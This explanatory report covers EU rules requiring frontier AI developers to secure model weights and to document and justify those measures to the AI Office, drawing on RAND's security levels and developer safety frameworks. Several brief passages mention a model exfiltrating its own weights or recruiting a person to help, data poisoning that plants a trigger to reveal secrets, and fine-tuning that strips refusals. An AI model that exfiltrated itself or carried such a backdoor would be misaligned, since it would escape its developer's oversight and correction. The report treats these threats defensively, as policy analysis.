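# The duty of AI developers to document their security measures and justify them to a regulator

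## What is being protected, and why would a regulator ask for reasons?

Some laws now require developers of the most capable AI models to protect those models against theft, leaks and tampering, to record how they do so, and to explain to a public authority why the protection is sufficient. The European Union has the most detailed regime. Its AI Act imposes the duty, and a voluntary Code of Practice ("the Code"), drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, sets out one way to fulfil it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has had the power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

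### Model weights

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model performs well. A much smaller part of the model is its architecture, the design that determines how the numbers combine to turn an input into an output.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND singles out the weights because they embody all the data, algorithmic improvements and computing power that went into training. The report, which the Code names as relevant guidance, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights pays none of these costs, but needs two things to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent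 per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the model's architecture, which may be deducible from the weights.

A thief who copies the weights can also avoid most of the developer's safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes safeguards trained into a model, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, from those that operate around it, such as monitoring for misuse and limiting access to vetted users. Monitoring and access limits run on the developer's systems, so they don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. Trained refusals are copied with the weights, but the thief can take time to weaken them, for example by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of chosen examples). The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, lists fine-tuning attacks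 among the pressures that safety measures should withstand. The developer also cannot correct, suspend or recall a copy that runs on somebody else's machines.

Developers have more than weights to protect. Recital 115 of the AI Act, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles, also mentions algorithms, servers and data sets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats the know-how behind training as a separate problem. This know-how is very valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It sits in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, where an attempt to move them is easier to notice and block. A legal duty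 to protect weights is therefore more practical, but a developer that guarded them perfectly could still lose the knowledge a rival needs to build a similar model.

### Ways in which security can fail

Recital 115 lists accidental leakage, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattack, unauthorised access and theft. These risks overlap, but a measure that stops one may do nothing about another.

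Theft means that someone copies the weights and takes the copy out of the developer's control. Unauthorised access also covers an intruder, or an employee without clearance, who uses or inspects a model without taking anything. This can still do harm if that version lacks the public product's safeguards. Accidental release can happen without an attacker, through a single misconfigured server. It can be worse than theft because anyone can download the files. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

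Tampering alters a model in place, or alters the data and code that go into it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that the finished model reveals secrets when it encounters a trigger. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights and excludes model integrity, so a developer that follows it closely may not have protected its model against alteration.

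A model might also copy its own weights out of secure storage. The Code's glossary uses the term "(self-)exfiltration", which covers access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. Shah and colleagues mention a mixed case, in which a misaligned model (one that knowingly acts against its developer's intent) recruits a malicious person to help it get its weights out.

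Jailbreaking, in which a user with ordinary access gets a model to do something it should refuse, is only marginally part of this subject. The Code covers it under safety measures, while its security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

### Who might attack

How much protection a model needs depends on who is trying to attack it. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the scale.

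| Class of attacker | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with sensitive access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
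| Leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are in the same row as crime syndicates because RAND judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment. Unlike a syndicate, a disgruntled researcher has little money and no hacking infrastructure, but already works inside the organization. Besides having larger budgets than criminals, states can intercept communications, give their agents legal cover and plan over years. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year.

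The Code uses simpler categories. Its "non-state external threats" resemble RAND's crime syndicates. They are groups of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Its "insider threats" range from senior managers to industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and also include AI models and accidental leakage. Each company that signs the Code must set a Security Goal, which states the threat actors its security is meant to stop.

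An AI model resembles an insider because its developer gives it access to code and internal systems so that it can do useful work. Shah and colleagues therefore propose treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. A model can cause harm even without bad intent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access might show restricted material to an employee who has no right to see it.

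### Why outsiders cannot observe security

Once a model is on the market, outsiders can test some of its safety properties by querying it, but they cannot test the developer's security this way. Customers would not notice if someone copied the weights, because the original would stay in place and the service would keep running. A year without a reported theft could mean that the developer defended itself well, that no serious attacker tried, or that someone took the weights undetected.

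According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate the threat.

A year without a discovered theft is only weak evidence that a developer's security is strong, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that a serious attacker targets the developer in half of all years, and that the developer discovers one in five successful thefts within the year. If security is weak and four in five attacks succeed, the chance of a year without a discovered theft is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 92%. If security is strong and one in ten attacks succeeds, the chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2), or 99%. An observer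 who initially thought weak and strong security equally likely would put the chance of strong security at about 52% after one such year, and at only about 68% after ten in a row.

A list of security measures does not settle the question either, because even a long one may leave open the route an attacker will use. RAND identified 38 methods of attack in nine categories, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and warned that strong protection against one category does not protect against the others. Organisations that invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have still suffered severe breaches. Most of RAND's experts agreed that nobody yet knows how feasible the methods specific to AI systems are.

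A developer knows far more about its security than any outsider, and RAND accepts that the developer cannot responsibly publish all of it. Yet the judgement of its security team can affect people outside the company, who would bear much of the harm from a stolen model. RAND therefore argues that policymakers and developers need a shared understanding of how much security particular measures actually provide.

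Asking for reasons is useful because a regulator that cannot observe the outcome can still examine the developer's argument, including which attackers the developer had in mind, which routes of attack it considered, and what evidence it has that each one is closed. But a well-written argument can rest on false facts or overlook a route, so the value of asking depends on how well the regulator can check the answers.

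### Four separate duties

Discussions of AI security law often conflate four obligations: to have security measures, to record them, to justify them, and to let someone verify them. Suppose that a developer allows only twelve employees to read the weights directly. It fulfils the duty to have measures if it actually enforces the restriction. To fulfil the duty to record, it must be able to produce the list of names, the dates of any changes and the log of who opened which files.

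To justify the measure, the developer must also explain why twelve people is few enough, what would happen if a foreign intelligence service bribed one of them, and which other control would then detect the copying. Someone other than the developer does the verification. An auditor might compare the list with the actual permissions on the servers, or hired testers might try to read the weights from an account that isn't on the list.

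A developer can meet any one of these duties and fail the rest. It may have strong controls that it never documented, or keep thorough records of weak ones. An inspector can also confirm that every measure is in place without learning whether those measures would stop the attackers that matter.

The Code contains all four. Signatories commit to implement security measures, keep track of those measures and the key decisions behind them, and explain in a report to the AI Office how the measures meet their Security Goal. They also pass on any available reports from external security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. Most of this material stays between the company and the regulator. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the Code for requiring companies to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. With little public scrutiny, oversight depends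 heavily on the AI Office's own expertise. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting asked the Commission to enlarge the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

### Who is covered in the EU, and from when

The security duty applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as the entity that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that entity is based. Placing a model on the market includes offering it through a cloud service or building it into an app. It can also include purely internal use, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

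Under the Act, a model presents systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model should not be classified as presenting systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk.

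The drafters of the Code assumed that these rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, but warned in July 2025 that the threshold might soon capture far more. Epoch AI, a research group, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold. One provider may have several of these models, so the count does not by itself contradict the drafters' assumption. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens more models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. If the number of providers also grows, the AI Office will be applying a text written for a handful of leading companies to many that are well behind them. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

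Some models above the threshold are exempt from the Code's security commitment. A developer does not have to protect the weights of a model it has made publicly available for download, or of a model less capable than one anyone can already download; a thief would gain little from stealing either.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still comply with the Act. It too must give the Commission reasons, because it has to show that it complies by other means and argue that those means are adequate. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, as CSET noted. The European Commission (2026) stated in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most relevant providers had signed.

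The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not enforce them and relied on technical discussions with providers. On 2 August 2026 it gained formal powers, including fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It postponed other parts of the Act, but the National Law Review confirms that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

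Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply. The later date applies to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Code's drafters named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market.

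## What must a developer do and write down under EU law?

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article lists no measures, and the Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115 is somewhat more specific. It names the assets to secure, from weights to data sets, and suggests operational security measures, cybersecurity policies, established technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access, all "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". A recital guides the interpretation of an article but creates no obligation. A provider that neglected its data sets, for example, would break the law only if this made its protection inadequate.

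The duty begins before a model reaches customers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities, and include everything the provider later does to the model, before or after launch. A half-finished model on a training cluster therefore needs protection, as does a variant fine-tuned for the provider's own staff. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

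Neither the article nor the recital prescribes particular security documents. Most of the detail about what to write, and when, comes from the Code.

### From "adequate" to a Security Goal

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines "adequate" more precisely. Under Commitment 6, signatories must have security that keeps the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access or theft at an acceptable level.

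The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and records them in its Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. For four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It then outlines the security measures it would need at each tier and justifies why using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because someone may circumvent or disable its measures. The signatory therefore chooses both the criteria and the security measures, and the AI Office receives its reasons for each.

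The signatory then defines its Security Goal, which must cover at least non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other threat actors the signatory expects. The goal must also take into account its models' current and likely future capabilities.

The signatory must then implement measures that meet the goal. Appendix 4 of the Code lists measures, each with a mitigation objective. A signatory may replace a listed measure, for instance because its computing infrastructure works differently, if the replacement achieves the same objective. The signatory may also phase measures in as a model becomes more capable, so a model early in training does not need all the protection of a finished one.

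The measures must stay in place until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if it has withdrawn the model from sale. A company that intends to publish its weights must protect them until release, unless the model qualifies for the exemption below.

### When a weaker model is exempt

The exemption from Commitment 6 for models less capable than a downloadable one is hard to apply, because the Code does not specify how to compare capabilities. A model may be worse than a downloadable one at programming but better at biology. The Code has a fairly precise test for allowing lighter reporting on models that resemble one already judged safe. The newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and must have no known features that would materially increase the risk. The security exemption has no such test. But signatories accept that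 the Code's provisions serve to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the most defensible reading is that a model must be weaker in every respect that matters to systemic risk. A model that equals the best downloadable one is not exempt, since the Code requires it to be inferior.

The comparison applies to each version of a model separately, so a small or restricted version may be exempt while the full version is not. More models also become exempt whenever a developer publishes stronger weights. A competitor's release could therefore end a signatory's obligation under Commitment 6 for a model it had already been protecting.

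The exemption is also broader than its rationale, which is that a thief would gain little. It removes all of Commitment 6's protections, including those against sabotage, such as checking training data for signs of tampering. A saboteur who alters a model that millions of people use can do harm even if a better model is free to download. Article 55 still applies to an exempt model if it presents systemic risk, because a code of practice cannot amend the Act. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

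This exemption is separate from the Act's exemption for free and open-source models. The Act's exemption lifts some documentation duties, but the European Commission notes that it does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that publishes the weights of such a model must still assess and reduce the model's risks and, if it has signed the Code, report on them.

### What the Model Report must explain

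Before placing a model on the market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The core of the documentation duty is Measure 7.3(3), under which the report must contain:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security measures that the signatory has implemented;
- an explanation of how these measures meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights; and
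- a justification for each departure from a listed measure, showing how the replacement achieves the same objective.

The explanation is the most demanding item. Listing a goal and the measures taken does not satisfy it. Suppose a company's goal includes stopping a disgruntled engineer from copying the model's weights, and its measures include encrypted storage and staff training. Encryption does little against an engineer whose job requires the decrypted weights. The company would have to identify a measure that stops the engineer, or at least detects the copying in time, and explain why it expects that measure to work.

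A signatory must describe how far it follows RAND's recommendations or an international standard, but it does not have to follow either. This still helps a regulator, because a company that follows only half of a well-known set of recommendations must say so and can expect questions about why.

A company that departs from a listed measure has to justify what it does instead. One listed measure is background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, to protect the weights from hostile people who seek work at the company to get at them. A company that could not run these checks in one country might instead bar everyone employed there from the systems that hold the weights. Its report would have to show that the bar covers the same people and that nobody can get round it through a colleague's account. It would not be enough to say that checks were impractical.

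Samwald and colleagues ask for more candour about safety measures than about security measures. A signatory must describe the limitations of its safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the item on security has no equivalent requirement. Other parts of the signatory's report partly fill this gap. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and a list of foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A company that relies on a particular kind of secure chip should arguably list the discovery of a serious flaw in that chip as one such condition. The report must also compare the model's risks with and without mitigations, and outline any new security measures planned for later versions.

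The Code requires detail in proportion to the risk, which leaves companies considerable discretion over how much detail to give. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found similar discretion in the rules on biological risk, and concluded that companies' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The same problem could easily arise with security, since two companies may divide the same set of controls into ten measures or a hundred.

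### Reports from outside reviewers

Measure 7.4 requires the company to pass on any available security reviews by external reviewers who are financially, operationally and managerially independent of it and reach their conclusions free of its control. The reviewers decide whether to publish their findings, and the company does not endorse the findings by passing them on.

The word "available" limits this duty considerably. The Code lists regular external reviews as a way to make up for inadequate internal expertise, so a company that considers its own security team good enough may have no report to pass on. If no outside evaluator took part in testing the model itself, the Model Report must explain why one of the permitted exceptions applied. The Code has no matching requirement for security reviews, even though security is harder to observe from outside.

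### Keeping the report up to date

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. Under Measure 7.6, this can happen when a condition the signatory listed comes true or when the model gains capabilities through further training or new tools. Serious incidents and near misses also count, even if they involve a similar model rather than the signatory's own. A theft at a competitor with comparable defences could therefore oblige a signatory to revisit its own report.

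The signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete an update. But if it triggers the update by deliberately changing the model, for example by adding tools that make it more capable, it must reassess the risks and finish the update before offering the changed model on the market.

For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. None of these exceptions depends on the state of the company's security. A company could lose half its security team and, if the model had not changed, skip the six-monthly update. It would still have to update the report if the loss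 materially undermined its case for accepting the risk, but the company itself initially judges whether it does.

A signatory must also assess its Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework has become inadequate or is not being followed. The Code mentions security measures that have become materially less effective as a possible reason. The assessment must record each time the signatory did not follow its Framework, and why. If the signatory finds a risk of further lapses, it must plan how to prevent them.

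### Delivery to the AI Office

The company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and to any update within five business days of approving it internally. The company may not redact the report unless national security laws that apply to it require redaction. An unredacted account of a developer's defences would help an attacker, so the Code allows delivery through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep such information confidential.

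A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the reasons for accepting the model's risks and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. It need not contain the material required by Measure 7.3, which includes the Security Goal, the security measures and the explanation that connects them. A model can therefore be on sale for up to three weeks before the AI Office has seen the case for its security.

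A signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. By about a week before launch, the Office should therefore know what level of security the signatory considers necessary in general, but not how it protects this particular model.

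The European Commission considers that the Act's duty to report serious incidents covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including theft of the weights and self-exfiltration. Under the Code, a signatory must send an initial report within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement in such a breach. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

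### Records and public summaries

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety measures, but does not list its security measures. Signatories must keep these documents for at least ten years after placing the model on the market, and need to give them to the AI Office only if it asks.

A later paragraph of the same measure does cover security records. It requires signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and the Code's glossary includes security in mitigation. They must also keep a record of their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or more innovative method. But this paragraph comes after the ten-year rule and sets no retention period. Records relating to serious incidents have a separate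 minimum of five years. The order of the text suggests that the ten-year rule doesn't apply to security records, although one could argue that "documentation" in that rule means everything in the measure. A cautious company would keep its security records for ten years anyway, since an investigation into stolen weights might begin long after the theft.

Signatories do not have to collect these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves work, particularly for companies that already hold the information in ticketing systems and access logs. It also creates a risk that a company will reconstruct its reasons for a measure afterwards. A decision log written when the company chose the measure is better evidence of its thinking than a memo written after the AI Office asks.

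The public receives much less information. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken their security or expose sensitive commercial information. The summaries therefore describe the security measures only at a high level.

### What signing changes

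The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains all the commitments described above. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the companies that had not signed. A signature does not prove that a company has a model with systemic risk, because providers of less capable models may sign too.

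For signatories of the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to it. It may also treat the commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Signing gives a company an accepted method of showing that it complies, but the company still has to use that method to demonstrate compliance. Under the Commission's guidelines, only harmonised standards, which are formal European technical standards, carry a presumption of compliance, meaning that the authority has to disprove it. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a French law firm's guide, contradicted the guidelines by telling companies that signing the Code should also bring this presumption.

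The European Commission allows signatories to withdraw from the Code at any time. It plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite companies to sign each new version. In 2025 it gave the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6 as an example of measures that might take time to implement, and promised to treat signatories that had not finished as acting in good faith. It set no end date for this leniency, although it can now impose fines.

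The AI Office chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the meeting of 17 July 2026 covered monitoring how people use models, clauses that let a company take more risk in response to competitors, and copyright. CADE's account does not mention any discussion of how to protect model weights.

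### What a non-signatory must show

A provider that has not signed the Code must report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission suggests explaining them through a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. For security, the provider could go through Appendix 4 item by item. For each item, it would point to evidence that it does what the Code describes, explain why its alternative works at least as well, or explain why the risk does not require any measure.

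The Code thus affects companies that rejected it. GovAI notes that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of alternative approaches. Interface, a European technology policy think tank, expected it to show how the Commission would interpret the Act. A non-signatory can still argue that the Code is wrong on some point, but the Commission has already endorsed the text.

Non-signatories do not have to follow the Code's timetable or provide six-monthly updates, and the guidelines set no deadline or format for their explanation. However, the Commission expects them to report proactively. It warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply, so they need good records too. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission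 require any provider to produce the documentation needed to demonstrate compliance. The AI Office sent its first such requests in August 2026, and one set concerned safety and security.

### Smaller companies

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may give less detail in their Model Reports to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. Commitment 6 does not lower the security standard for small companies, so the protection they describe must still meet their Security Goal in full. This is right, because a developer's small size does not make its stolen model less dangerous. Meeting the goal may be difficult for a start-up that can afford to train a powerful model on rented computers but has only two or three security staff.

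### The missing standard

Under the Act, the Code is meant to be temporary, until harmonised standards replace it. Following those standards would give companies a presumption of conformity with the Act, which following the Code does not. European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission has checked them and published a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal.

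No harmonised standard exists for the security duty in Article 55. The Commission can request standards for general-purpose models under a provision reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. But the Commission states that the standards now in preparation concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for selecting job applicants. Cybersecurity is one of the ten areas covered by its request for those standards, but a standard for high-risk systems would not settle how to protect the weights of a leading model.

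The standards for high-risk systems are late. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was delaying the launch of standards for general-purpose models so that it could test the Code first.

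There is a good argument for waiting, because a standard written now might fix in place measures that soon prove inadequate. But until a standard exists, no provider can point to one to shift the burden of proof to the regulator. In the meantime, the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented other relevant technical standards when it assesses cybersecurity. The Commission could also adopt its own common specifications if standards are late or poor, or give the Code general validity across the EU by a formal act.

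The table below lists the documents in which a provider deals with security. All rows except the last describe signatories of the Code.

| Document | What it contains on security | For whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Risk tiers and the security needed at each | AI Office | Company approves it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before market launch; delivery within five business days of approval; assessment at least every 12 months after launch |
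| Model Report | Security Goal, all measures, how they meet the goal, reasons for departures, available external reviews | AI Office | Market launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Interim Model Report | Reasons for accepting the model's risks; no description of security measures required | AI Office | Without delay, if the full report is late |
| Updated Model Report | Revised content and a log of changes | AI Office | Within a reasonable time of the triggering event; before release if a deliberate change triggers it; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
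| Serious incident reports | Course of the breach, harm, response and, in the final report, root cause | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Five days after awareness for a serious cybersecurity breach; then at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Internal records | Processes, measures, key decisions and reasons for chosen methods | AI Office, on request | Continuous; no express retention period for security measures, five years for incident records |
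| Public summaries | High-level description of measures, without sensitive details | Public | No fixed date; only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Non-signatory's explanation | Measures and how they ensure compliance, for instance in a gap analysis | AI Office | No date in the Commission's guidelines |

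## How much security is enough for a given model?

The Code requires signatories to set a Security Goal, but it does not specify which goal suits which model. To choose one, a developer must work out what harm a thief could do with the model, who would want to steal it for that purpose, and how much protection would stop them. For example, a foreign intelligence service might mount a major operation to steal a model that could replace a team of weapons scientists, but it has little reason to steal one that writes good advertising copy.

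RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines the usual scale for measuring protection, which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs against one of RAND's five classes of attacker.

### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What distinguishes it | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial products and cloud services | No number given |
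| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Industry best practice applied everywhere, without blind spots; insiders are outside its scope | No number given |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Very few people and programs can reach the weights | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware enforces the critical protections, because software alone is no longer trustworthy | Four |
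| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Except in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection | Eight |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim this.

RAND also distinguishes a security level, which is a result, from its benchmark, the list of measures RAND estimates to be the minimum for that result. A developer could implement the whole SL3 benchmark and still fall short of SL3 because someone forgot a less protected copy of the weights on an old server. RAND offers the benchmarks as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance standard, and does not specify which models need which level.

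To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. With their help, it scored each of its 38 methods of attack from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 for each class of attacker. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 security. RAND then generally placed each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it counters. Suppose that reading data from a computer's electromagnetic emissions scored 1 for the three weaker classes and 3 for leading state-backed groups. Shielding against it would first appear in SL4. Eight methods fit this pattern, and a company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered them.

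The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to meet SL4 therefore rests on much weaker expert agreement than a claim to meet SL2.

### Later work on the scale

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since built a parallel scale for the know-how behind training, with 44 methods of attack and five "insight security levels".

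Work on the top level, SL5, has gone further. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of a standard written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025. The task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, an established American catalogue of security controls, and lists only what SL5 would add or change. It also widens the scope beyond theft to include tampering and disruption, and beyond weights to include research software and the data that go into and come out of a model.

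The draft requires all systems with direct access to the weights to be in a single building, and large transfers out of that building to be made on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. SL5 would therefore change how companies that train this way do research, as well as what they spend on security.

### How developers match levels to models

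Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out capability thresholds and the protection a model needs once it crosses one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework that OpenAI adopted under the Code. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a RAND security level for each of its thresholds.

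| Developer | Capability threshold | Security that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Company: its existing "ASL-3" package of protections, or better. Industry: precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic | Ability to replace the scarce experts needed for novel chemical or biological weapons | Company: at least ASL-3 protections. Industry: roughly SL4 |
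| Anthropic | Full automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research | Company: ambitious security research and central logs of all critical development work. Industry: roughly SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Critical | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
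| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | One list of controls, not divided by tier; no RAND level |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation | SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial acceleration of AI research | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of AI research | SL4 |

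These documents are hard to compare. For a model that helps people make weapons, Google DeepMind specifies SL2, while Anthropic specifies its own package of security measures. OpenAI's public summary describes controls for such a model, including encryption and multi-party approval, but doesn't state which outside attackers they should stop. The unredacted framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be more specific, since the Code requires it to outline the security needed at each tier.

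SL2, the level Google DeepMind recommends, is also lower than the Code allows. RAND excludes insiders from SL2, but the Code requires every Security Goal to cover them, along with well-funded criminal groups. Google has signed the Code, so if such a model falls under Commitment 6, the company must protect it better than it recommends.

At the top of the scale, the sources disagree on substance. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both associate the full automation of AI research with SL4. Thiergart and colleagues name a company approaching that point as a primary use case for SL5, because a state could gain enormously from a model that speeds up its own AI programme. Anthropic says the level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible safety regime. If the major powers had all joined such a regime, SL4 might be enough. Without one, a state would very likely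 make stealing such a model a top priority.

The usefulness of a security level also depends on the threshold that triggers it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, criticised the High threshold for cyberattacks as vague. The threshold requires a model to automate parts of an attack, so a model that made human hackers far more productive without automating their work might not cross it.

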